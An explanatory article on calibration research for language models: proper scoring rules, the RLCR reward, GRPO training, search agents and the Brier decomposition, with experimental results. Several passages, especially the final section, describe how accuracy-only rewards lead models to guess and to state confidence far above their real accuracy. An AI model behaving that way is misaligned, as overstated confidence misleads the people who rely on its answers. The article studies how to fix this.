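# When Reward Incentives Fail to Remove Systematic Errors in Trained Models

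## Calibration, scoring rules and reward training

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its output scores well on some measure. People who rely on the model's answers care how often they are right and whether there is any sign of which ones are wrong. Some measures cover both, because no response scores better on average than the answer most likely to be correct, given with its true probability of being correct. Training on such measures still leaves some errors in place. A model may state 95% confidence in its answers on an unfamiliar subject when only half are right, or return the same false answer however often someone repeats the question.

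### From predicting text to earning rewards

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers run the model over a very large body of text. At every point, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, writes out the quantity that pretraining reduces, usually called cross-entropy loss: the average, over all positions, of −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A token given probability 1/2 contributes one bit and a token given probability 1/1024 contributes ten, so unlikely tokens raise the average more. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes the other techniques of modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from pretraining.

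The loss measures how well a model predicts text, so it favors true claims only to the extent that the text is true. If nine in ten documents repeat a popular mistake, a model minimizes the loss by giving the mistake a probability of about 0.9.

The model next goes through reward training, a form of reinforcement learning. It samples several answers to each question, drawing each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers can differ. A grader scores each answer, and a weight update makes higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. For questions with a checkable solution, the standard score is the accuracy reward, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

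Methods of this kind go by the name of policy gradient, the "policy" being the model considered as a probability distribution π over outputs. The aim is to make the expected reward J as large as possible, and each update moves the weights in the direction

gradient of J = average of [ A × gradient of log π(answer | question) ]

Here A, the advantage, measures how well the answer did. Training raises the probability of the answer's tokens when A is positive and lowers it when A is negative. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes the simplest version, REINFORCE, in which the advantage is the reward itself. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) instead subtracts the average reward for a group of answers to the same question. Most versions then divide by the spread of the group's rewards.

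*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the best-known account of GRPO at scale. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question and ran 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each. Fixed rules checked the mathematical answers, and a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. An equally weighted reward went to responses that put the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags, but nobody graded the reasoning itself. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

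Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to a question are right. The average reward is 0.25, so before any division each right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. Other algorithms estimate the advantage differently, but *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that they share the objective of raising the probability of tokens that lead to correct answers.

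Training on this objective can stop a model's samples from reflecting its uncertainty. Suppose a question has two candidate answers and, on the evidence available to the model, the first has a 0.6 chance of being right and the second 0.4. If the model gives the first answer a fraction s of the time, its average reward is 0.6s + 0.4(1 − s), or 0.4 + 0.2s, which is highest at s = 1. The best policy is therefore to give the first answer every time. That is a sensible choice of answer, but the samples no longer show the 60:40 split. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on training a decision model, states that "such a reward trains the answer, not the probability". Answer consistency is how concentrated a model's answers to one question are on a single option, whether or not that option is right. In the example, reward training drives consistency towards 1, while the chance that the first answer is right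 stays at 0.6.

### Stated confidence and its measures

One can also ask the model to state its confidence, meaning the probability that its answer is right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests this by asking for a letter from A to D and a number from 0 to 100, where 25 is the right number for a pure guess. It counts a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would favour models that refuse most often on hard questions. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have the model reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty, and then state its confidence.

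The "true chance" that a model's answer is right is best read as a frequency, the share it answers correctly among all the questions that look the same given its information and computation. The capital of Australia is not a matter of chance, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that once an answer is given, its objective probability of being right is 0 or 1. But a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain whether it is right.

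Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are correct. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence (Damani and colleagues use ten) and take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and its best possible value is zero.

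A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero. *CALIBER* (2026) warns against reporting ECE alone for this reason. ECE does not measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 at chance level and 1 for perfect separation.

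Calibration also depends on which questions are asked. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) gives an extreme example in which only the questions that a model answers wrongly are kept. Any confidence above zero is then too high, even if the model was well calibrated on the full set. In practice, the concern is that good calibration on the training questions does not guarantee good calibration on out-of-distribution questions, meaning questions unlike those used in training.

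A model's stated confidence can be less informative than the consistency of its answers. Matta and colleagues put 1,500 factual questions to a reasoning model from the Qwen family, sampled 16 answers to each, and compared several ways of extracting a confidence. The confidence scores the model wrote clustered near certainty and had an AUROC below 0.6. The share of samples that agreed with a given answer had an AUROC of 0.825. Consistency was therefore still quite informative for this model, which had evidently not reached the limit in the two-answer example, where every sample is the same.

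### Why the Brier score favours the truth

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. The rule is proper if stating the true probability minimizes the expected penalty, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a higher expected penalty. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) traces much of the theory to weather forecasting and prediction markets, where the rules were meant to give forecasters a reason to report what they believed. The same formulas are also used as training losses.

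The most common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Let p be the true chance of being right and q the stated confidence. The proof that the rule is proper takes two lines:

expected Brier score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on q. The first is never negative and is zero only when q = p, so stating the true probability is the unique best choice.

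Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. Suppose the penalty is the plain distance between confidence and outcome, rather than its square, and p = 0.6. The average penalty is then 0.48 for stating 0.6 but only 0.40 for stating 1.0, so exaggerating confidence lowers the expected penalty.

The log score is the other widely used proper rule. The penalty is −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, and the expected penalty, −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), again has its only minimum at q = p. Pretraining's cross-entropy loss is the log score applied to the choice among all possible next tokens, so training uses a proper rule from its first stage, though at that stage it scores predictions of text. The log and Brier scores differ most when a confident answer is wrong. At a confidence of 0.99, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the log penalty (with natural logarithms) is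 4.6. Raising the confidence to 0.9999 barely changes the Brier penalty but raises the log penalty, which has no upper limit, to 9.2.

The algebra also shows that the incentive is small near the true probability. If p = 0.6, a model that states 0.7 scores worse by (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01 on average than one that states 0.6. A single answer given at 0.6 scores 0.16 if it is right and 0.36 if it is wrong, so the preference for the true number shows only over many answers.

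### Splitting the score

Two models can have the same Brier score for quite different reasons, and a decomposition due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy separates them. Put all answers with the same stated confidence into one group. Group k holds a share w of the answers, with confidence q and accuracy a, and ā is the accuracy over all groups. Within each group the two-line proof applies with a in place of p, so the group's average score is (q − a)² + a(1 − a). Averaging over groups and rearranging the second term, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) does line by line, gives

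Brier score = Σ w(q − a)² − Σ w(a − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

The first sum is the calibration error. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) notes that ECE makes the same comparison using absolute gaps instead of squared ones. The second sum is resolution, which measures how far the groups differ in accuracy. It has a minus sign because higher resolution is better. The remaining term, base uncertainty, depends only on how often the model is right overall, so changing the confidence numbers cannot affect it.

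Suppose a set of 100 answers contains 60 that are right. Model A gives each answer a 0.6 probability of being right, so its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Model B gives 0.9 to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.3 to the other 50, of which 15 are right. The first group contributes 45 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 = 4.5 and the second contributes 15 × 0.49 + 35 × 0.09 = 10.5, so B's Brier score is 15 / 100 = 0.15. Both models are calibrated, but only B distinguishes answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely to be. Model C sorts the answers into the same two groups as B but is overconfident, giving 1.0 where B gives 0.9 and 0.6 where B gives 0.3.

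| Model | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.81 |

Model C has the worst ECE of the three models but a better Brier score than Model A, because its overconfidence raises the score by less than its sorting of cases lowers it. Replacing every 1.0 with 0.9 and every 0.6 with 0.3 corrects the overconfidence and turns C into Model B. No such relabelling can fix A, because A gives every case the same probability.

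The distinction between labelling errors and sorting errors is not specific to the Brier score. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derives a split into calibration and resolution for proper scores in general. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) use two terms, calibration and refinement (base uncertainty minus resolution). They show that refinement is the lowest score anyone could reach by relabelling the existing groups, so a forecaster can score lower only by sorting the cases better.

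Real systems show both problems. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compared several sources of confidence, including a dedicated output layer called the "confidence score head". That layer had the highest resolution of any method, 0.064, but its calibration error of 0.07 offset this advantage, and its Brier score of 0.16 was no better than that of a constant guess at the base rate. Damani and colleagues trained a model with the accuracy reward alone on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. The model was right 63.0% of the time, with a Brier score of 0.37, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. It would have received the same scores by stating 100% confidence in every answer. Stating 63% every time would have lowered the Brier score to 0.23 without improving the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

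Sometimes the information exists inside a model and does not reach the number it writes. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared stated confidence with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In both model families the probe had almost no calibration error and the higher resolution, while the written numbers were overconfident and separated right from wrong poorly. (The split is only approximate when unequal confidences share a bin, but the discrepancy in that comparison was at most 0.006.)

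### What a correct incentive promises

A correct incentive is a reward whose expected value is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states that answer's true chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that such rewards exist. They show that, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being right, and that among answers with truthful confidence, it is highest for the one most likely to be right. Their reward is the accuracy reward minus the Brier score. It is an example of a scoring-rule reward, which is any reward that includes a proper scoring rule applied to the model's stated confidence.

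Rewarding accuracy alone gives a model no reason to state its true confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for a reward: higher stated confidence should raise the reward when the answer is right and lower it when the answer is wrong, stating the true probability of being right should maximize the expected reward, and the expected reward should always rise with that probability. The accuracy reward satisfies only a weak form of these conditions. It ignores stated confidence, so stating the true probability earns the same expected reward as stating any other.

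These results describe the best attainable score but do not guarantee that training reaches it. The theorem applies to one question at a time and lets the answer and the confidence take any value, whereas a real model must use a single set of weights for every question and reaches those weights by small steps from wherever pretraining left it. Tan and colleagues mention limited capacity and difficult optimization as reasons why a developer might have to trade accuracy against calibration. "True chance" also depends on which evidence is considered. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, separates a reporting gap, between the stated forecast and the best forecast from the evidence the model gathered, from an information gap, between that best forecast and what all the evidence available at the time would support. A proper score makes it optimal to close the reporting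 gap, but a truthful report can still rest on poor evidence.

People can also fail to do what an incentive rewards. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells were cancerous, and in the last phase their chance of a $4 bonus depended on their Brier score. Two of the three groups were about as badly calibrated in that phase as in the first, unpaid one. The group that improved had practised while seeing an AI system's cautious probabilities, and its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. The experiment varied the display but not the payment, so it is indirect evidence about incentives, but the paper also cites earlier work in which proper scoring rules failed to improve people's calibration.

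A language model's behaviour can fail to match the intended incentive for six reasons. First, a reward formula that looks proper can still give a higher reward for a deliberate error at low confidence than for an honest attempt. Second, the training algorithm may distort a sound reward when it updates the weights, possibly by dividing by the spread of rewards. Third, outcomes are noisy. The grader records a 1 or a 0 even when the underlying probability is 0.6, and many events happen only once. Fourth, a model can state its confidence truthfully only by drawing on something inside it that differs between its right and wrong answers. If nothing differs, the best it can do is give a constant, as Model A does. Fifth, a policy gradient acts only on answers that the model produces. If every sample contains the same mistake, the better answer never earns a reward, and the result may be a confident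 error, a wrong answer that the model gives consistently and with high stated confidence. Sixth, some habits date from pretraining, where the target was text people had written, and a reward that those habits seldom affect does little to change them.

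## What scoring-rule rewards fix and what they leave

Damani and colleagues trained a model on the reward they had proved correct, the accuracy reward minus the Brier score. They presented the method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error that the accuracy reward leaves on questions like those in training, and about half of the error on unfamiliar questions.

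### The RLCR experiment

The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion weights, in its pretrained-only version. They built 20,000 training questions from HotpotQA, where each question normally comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the necessary facts. They kept both of those paragraphs in a third of the questions, deleted one in another third, and deleted both in the rest, always leaving eight paragraphs in total. A careful reader could therefore notice that evidence was missing in two-thirds of the questions.

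One such question was about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the paragraphs only described films he had appeared in. After RLCR, the model answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4 and wrote in its analysis that no paragraph gave his nationality. The model trained on accuracy alone answered "American". Both answers were marked wrong because they had to match the reference answer, "Lithuanian-born French", exactly.

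The training algorithm was GRPO, with 32 sampled responses to each question. Responses that put each part in the right place earned a further reward, weighted the same as the calibration reward. The main comparison was a copy of the same model trained on the same questions with the accuracy reward. That copy had not been trained to state its confidence, so the researchers added a sentence at the end of its output prompting it for a number from 0 to 100. They also tried to get a better confidence estimate for its answers in three other ways: a classifier, which was another copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to predict whether the answers were right; a simple probe on the model's internal activations; and the average probability the model had given to the tokens of its answer.

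In each cell of the table, the first figure is for HotpotQA and the second is the average over six unfamiliar datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% / 53.3% | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Accuracy reward | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Accuracy reward, classifier | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.07 / 0.24 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.58 |
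| Accuracy reward, probe | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.10 / 0.38 | 0.24 / 0.38 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
| Accuracy reward, token probability | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.36 / 0.42 | 0.36 / 0.42 | 0.72 / 0.60 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.03 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.68 |

On 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both necessary paragraphs present, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37 with the accuracy reward and 0.03 with RLCR. Accuracy was 63.0% with the accuracy reward and 62.1% with RLCR, a difference well within each figure's margin of error of about three points.

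Most of this gain came from correcting the general level of confidence. RLCR's Brier score of 0.21 is only 0.02 better than the accuracy-trained model would have scored by always stating 63% confidence, so better separation of right answers from wrong ones contributed little. It contributed more on 500 held-out questions with evidence removed, where RLCR lowered ECE from 0.54 to 0.08. Accuracy on those questions was 44.4%, so always stating 44.4% confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.25. RLCR scored 0.19, with an AUROC of 0.80. This makes sense because the model can detect from the text that a paragraph is missing, which makes a wrong answer more likely.

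### Unfamiliar questions

On the six datasets not used in training, the accuracy reward made calibration worse, raising the average ECE from 0.40 in the untrained model to 0.46. With RLCR, the average was 0.21, but results varied widely between datasets.

| Dataset | Subject | RLCR accuracy | ECE, accuracy reward | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
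| TriviaQA | Trivia | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| GPQA | Expert-level science | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

TriviaQA has about the same accuracy as HotpotQA, and the model was almost as well calibrated on it. The two largest calibration errors are on the easiest and hardest datasets, in opposite directions. Confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. On CommonsenseQA that share was 8.7%, so overconfidence accounts for at most 0.09 of the 0.30 calibration error, and the rest must be underconfidence. On SimpleQA only 12.1% of answers were right, which limits underconfidence to 0.12, so at least 0.22 of the 0.34 is overconfidence.

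These figures imply that the RLCR model was less confident on the hard dataset, SimpleQA (at most 0.46 on average), than on the easy one, CommonsenseQA (at least 0.61). But the two averages were less than 60 points apart, while the accuracies were 79 points apart. On both datasets, giving every answer a confidence equal to the dataset's true accuracy would have produced a better Brier score than RLCR's confidences did (0.11 against 0.24 on SimpleQA, and 0.08 against 0.17 on CommonsenseQA). Damani and colleagues point out that the accuracy-trained model looks well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because it states 85–100% confidence everywhere and this dataset happens to be easy.

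An example from SimpleQA shows the kind of error that remains. The question was who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, and the answer is Annick Bricaud. The accuracy-trained model gave Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. After RLCR, the model gave a "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence and wrote that he was not a well-known figure in the field. The lower confidence is much more useful to anyone deciding whether to check the answer, but 25% is still high for a name with no basis.

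This is consistent with the proof that the reward is correct. No training question resembled these, so no reward depended on the model's confidence in its answers to them. The 0.21 measures how well a behavior the model learned on one kind of question carries over to others.

The researchers repeated the experiment with two other open models. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, from the Allen Institute for AI, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.38 under the accuracy reward and 0.09 under RLCR. On the unfamiliar datasets, it was 0.48 and 0.20. With the newer Qwen3-8B, ECE was 0.36 under the accuracy reward and 0.23 under RLCR on HotpotQA, and 0.29 and 0.17 on the unfamiliar datasets, so RLCR left more error on HotpotQA than on the unfamiliar datasets. The near-perfect 0.03 may therefore be partly due to the particular model.

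### Confidence that adds up to more than 1

Damani and colleagues also checked whether a model's confidences are consistent with one another, which requires no answer key. They sampled several responses to one question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1.

Suppose a model answers a question about someone's nationality eight times. Four responses say French (with confidences of 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5), three say Italian (0.6, 0.5 and 0.4), and one says Swiss (0.3). The average confidences for the three answers are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 1.4. Whatever the person's nationality, the total should not exceed 1, so it is 0.4 too high.

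On HotpotQA, the sums for the RLCR model clustered tightly around 1. On unfamiliar datasets, the sums exceeded the limit of 1 for both the RLCR model and the accuracy-trained model, but the RLCR model's sums were much closer to it.

A model's confidences in different answers to the same question can sum to more than 1 even when each is calibrated on its own. For example, if a question has two possible answers and each attempt finds the right one 70% of the time, a model that always states 0.7 is calibrated, but the sum is 1.4 once both answers appear. The fault in that case is that the model's confidence in each attempt doesn't account for the answers its other attempts would give. The test also misses confident errors when a model returns the same wrong answer every time, because there is only one confidence to add and the total can't exceed 1.

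Random variation in the model's stated confidence explains little of the remaining error. When the researchers kept an answer fixed and had the model write its uncertainty analysis again, the new confidence was usually close to the old one. Averaging over several analyses improved the Brier score only modestly.

### The reward and the written analysis

RLCR rewards calibrated confidence and also makes the model write about its uncertainty before giving a number. To separate the two effects, Damani and colleagues tested the RLCR model with instructions to skip this written analysis, and the accuracy-trained model with instructions to write one. The table gives ECE on HotpotQA, then the average ECE over the unfamiliar datasets.

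| Training | Without written analysis | With written analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.34 / 0.39 |
| RLCR | 0.09 / 0.26 | 0.03 / 0.21 |

The reward reduced error much more than the written analysis did. Asking the accuracy-trained model to reflect lowered its HotpotQA error by 0.03, whereas training with the calibration reward lowered it by 0.28 even when the model wrote no analysis at test time. Writing the analysis also more than doubled the length of the RLCR model's HotpotQA responses, from 113 tokens to 249. However, the RLCR model had written analyses throughout its training, so its error of 0.09 without them at test time does not show what the reward would achieve if the model had also trained without them.

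A further experiment suggests that the analysis mostly states what a capable reader could already infer from the solution. The researchers trained classifiers of three sizes to predict whether an answer was right, some from responses with an analysis and some from responses without one. The analyses improved the predictions of the two smaller classifiers, but the largest, with 7 billion parameters, did about as well either way.

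### Training the confidence and leaving the answers alone

A few months before RLCR, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) tried a narrower design in *Rewarding Doubt*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on trivia questions with the log score as the only reward. The model wrote its answer, then a confidence from 0 to 10, and the updates acted only on the confidence, so training could not lower accuracy by changing the answers. Before training, the model was right 63% of the time, with an ECE of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.59. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report that calibration was substantially better after training and that the improvement generalized to tasks the model had not trained on.

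The untrained model's answers already contained much of the missing information. When the same researchers sampled the model several times and used the agreement among its answers as the confidence, ECE was 0.11 and AUROC 0.82. An incentive to state confidence truthfully could therefore train the model to report information it already had.

Damani and colleagues adapted this design for comparison with RLCR. They started with their accuracy-trained model and used the Brier score to train only its analysis and confidence. On HotpotQA, the resulting model had an ECE of 0.08, close to RLCR's 0.03, but an AUROC of 0.53, compared with RLCR's 0.69. On the unfamiliar datasets, its AUROC was 0.57 and RLCR's was 0.68. The narrower training therefore corrected the level of confidence but hardly taught the model to distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones. The researchers suggest that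 accuracy training may have left the model's outputs too uniform for it to be a good starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may help each other.

### Agents that search and run code

Training a model to use a search engine may make it more confident in its wrong answers. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's confidence with and without tools, using only questions that every version of the model got wrong. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, average confidence rose from 0.88 without tools to 0.95 after reward training with a search engine. On problems from the 2024 AIME, it fell from 0.97 to 0.87 with a tool for running code. Their explanation is that faulty code often fails with an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not.

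They then trained search agents with a modified Brier reward, partly because RLCR's own reward had cost their agents accuracy. Under the modified version every right answer earns at least 1 and every wrong one at most 0, whatever the confidence. Accuracy stayed within about two and a half points of ordinary training, except that Qwen2.5-7B rose from 61% to 69% on Natural Questions. ECE fell for all three models:

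| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SimpleQA Verified (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 → 0.30 | 0.70 → 0.29 | 0.61 → 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.36 → 0.24 | 0.42 → 0.33 | 0.44 → 0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.45 → 0.27 | 0.41 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.11 |

More error remains on the two datasets that supplied the training questions than on the unfamiliar one, which is the reverse of the pattern in the original RLCR experiment. Unfamiliarity therefore cannot be the whole explanation here. For the 3B and 4B models, the Brier scores are within 0.003 of the ECE on every dataset. The two measures coincide when a model states only 0% or 100%, so these models had probably learned to call each answer right or wrong instead of estimating a probability. The reward doesn't favor this, because stating the true probability is still the best strategy as long as the reward weights right and wrong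 answers equally.

Xuan and colleagues applied the same reward to a 3B agent that solves mathematics problems by running code. ECE on MATH-500 fell from 0.15 to 0.06, but on the much harder AIME problems it fell only from 0.69 to 0.57 for 2024 and from 0.69 to 0.52 for 2025. A weak model can be calibrated if its stated confidence matches its low accuracy, so their conclusion that a model's reasoning ability limits its calibration can't be quite right as it stands. The agent without calibration training solved about 18% of the 2024 problems, and stating 20% confidence on every one would have given it an ECE of about 0.02. These agents either could not detect that the problems were far harder than usual or did not lower their stated confidence accordingly.

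In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained similar search agents with a reward that works like a bet. The agent states a confidence c, gains c if the answer is right and loses c if it is wrong. They score partly right answers in proportion and apply the bet to two confidences, one given after the last search and one given after the answer. This is not a proper scoring rule. If the agent has a chance p of being right, its expected gain is (2p − 1)c, which rises with c whenever p is above 0.5. An agent with a 0.6 chance of being right should therefore state the highest confidence it can. The researchers limit this effect by counting any confidence above 0.9 as 0.9 and any below 0.1 as 0.1, but the agent still does best by stating at least 0.9 when p is above 0.5 and at most 0.1 when p is below 0.5.

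Even so, the bet worked about as well as a proper rule. Over eight datasets, Qwen2.5-7B had an average ECE of 0.518 after ordinary reward training, 0.178 after training with the bet, and 0.188 when Xu and colleagues trained it with RLCR's reward, which uses a proper rule. RLCR's reward was clearly better on the two datasets that supplied the training questions, with an ECE of 0.10 against 0.17 on Natural Questions and 0.06 against 0.22 on HotpotQA. The bet was better on five of the other six.

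Temperature scaling, which involves no calibration training and only softens a trained model's probabilities by a single constant, had the lowest average ECE in that comparison, 0.151. But its AUROC was 0.54 and its Brier score 0.249, almost exactly what stating 50% every time would give. Training with the bet gave an AUROC of 0.71 and a Brier score of 0.220, so the model's confidences were of some use for choosing which answers to check.

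### Rewards with the same best confidence

Tan and colleagues tested a range of rewards whose expected value is highest when a model states the true probability, but which differ in how heavily they penalize overstating and understating it. One gives a model that states probability c a reward of c if its answer is right and c + ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. With a true probability of 0.6, stating 0.8 loses 0.077 in expected reward and stating 0.4 loses 0.038. Under the Brier score, either error loses 0.04. The models tended to err in the direction that their reward penalized less, so training had not reached the optimum that the rewards share, where the models would be equally calibrated.

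Lee and Lee (2026) provide another case in *RL-ARC*, perhaps unintentionally. They had models state their confidence in their reasoning as well as in their answer. They added penalties to RLCR's reward for high reasoning confidence when the answer is wrong, and for a gap between the two confidences when it is right. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on six datasets of other kinds. Average ECE on those datasets was 0.50 with the accuracy reward, 0.20 with RLCR and 0.16 with their method.

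With only the penalty for wrong answers, ECE was slightly lower still, at 0.15. Yet this penalty doesn't change the incentive for the answer confidence. A model can avoid the penalty completely by always stating a reasoning confidence of zero, and the best answer confidence is then the true probability, as under RLCR. The improvement must come from something in the learning process. A model that has just written a low confidence for its reasoning may tend to write a lower one for its answer.

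Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.54 on the unfamiliar datasets with both RLCR and the new method. The new method made the model less overconfident, but its confidence was no better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. Two other models had higher AUROCs with both methods. For Qwen3-8B, the new method lowered ECE from RLCR's 0.22 to 0.17 and raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.69. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, it lowered ECE from 0.28 to 0.19, while AUROC stayed at 0.64.

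### Confidence in the probability of a token

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, a team largely at Amazon, studied a different kind of confidence in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration Aware Reinforcement Learning*. Their models chose from a fixed list of options, and confidence was the probability a model assigned to the token for its choice. They compared GRPO training that rewarded accuracy with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the correct option directly, without writing any reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the log score on these option probabilities, so it applies a proper scoring rule to the same number that is used as confidence.

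Each kind of training improved the measure it targeted. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.3% with supervised fine-tuning and to 83.8% with reward training. Its ECE fell from 0.17 to 0.06 with supervised fine-tuning and to 0.15 with reward training. Supervised fine-tuning also had the lower ECE on XSTest, an unfamiliar set of safe and unsafe requests, at 0.07 compared with 0.14 for reward training.

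Yaldiz and colleagues examined whether a bonus for calibrated token probabilities, added to fix reward training, would have any less confident responses to reinforce. They sampled 64 responses to each question from the models before training. On CommonsenseQA, between 97.6% and 99.9% of the responses, depending on the model, gave the chosen option a probability above 0.99, so a policy gradient would have had almost no responses with lower confidence to reinforce.

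To find out why models give their chosen option a probability close to 1, researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported a different option. The model switched to that option in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The reasoning settles the choice before the model writes it, so the token probability reflects only how clearly the reasoning pointed to an option. When the model writes its confidence as a number, that number can vary between samples, so a scoring-rule reward can favor some values over others.

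Their remedy trains the probability of the choice directly, without sampling. The update moves that probability towards 1 if the choice is right, and moves all options towards equal probability if it is wrong. Expected calibration error for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.15 to 0.11 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.14 to 0.06 on XSTest, with accuracies of 82.4% and 88.7%. Part of the remaining overconfidence comes from the targets. With two options and a 0.6 chance of being right, the average target for the chosen option is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

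### The size of the models

Every model trained in these studies has about 8 billion weights or fewer, far below the strongest commercial systems. Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how their results would change with scale. The sizes tested give little basis for extrapolation, since Yaldiz and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily from 1.7 to 8 billion weights but saw no consistent trend in calibration. A frontier model might recognise unfamiliar questions better and so stay calibrated on more of them, but none of these experiments tests that. Nearly all of them also use short answers that a program can grade, so they don't show how well a scoring-rule reward would work on long reports, where an answer may be partly right and the grader may be uncertain.

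## Rewards that look correct but favour the wrong behaviour

A reward that contains a proper scoring rule can still be higher when a model gives up than when it tries. A developer can check for this on paper before training. For a question on which the model's best answer has a chance p of being right, the developer calculates the expected reward for everything the model could do, including declining to answer and giving an answer that is sure to be wrong. If the intended behavior doesn't have the highest expected reward, more effective training will make the model's behavior worse.

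### Accuracy rewards and guessing

Under the accuracy reward, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p, and "I don't know" has a reward of 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward whenever p is above zero. A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday can name a date at random and be right about one time in 365.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that if a grader marks answers only right or wrong and gives no credit for abstaining, some answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining. This is because at least one of the possible answers is right, so whatever probabilities a model assigns to them, at least one must be above zero.

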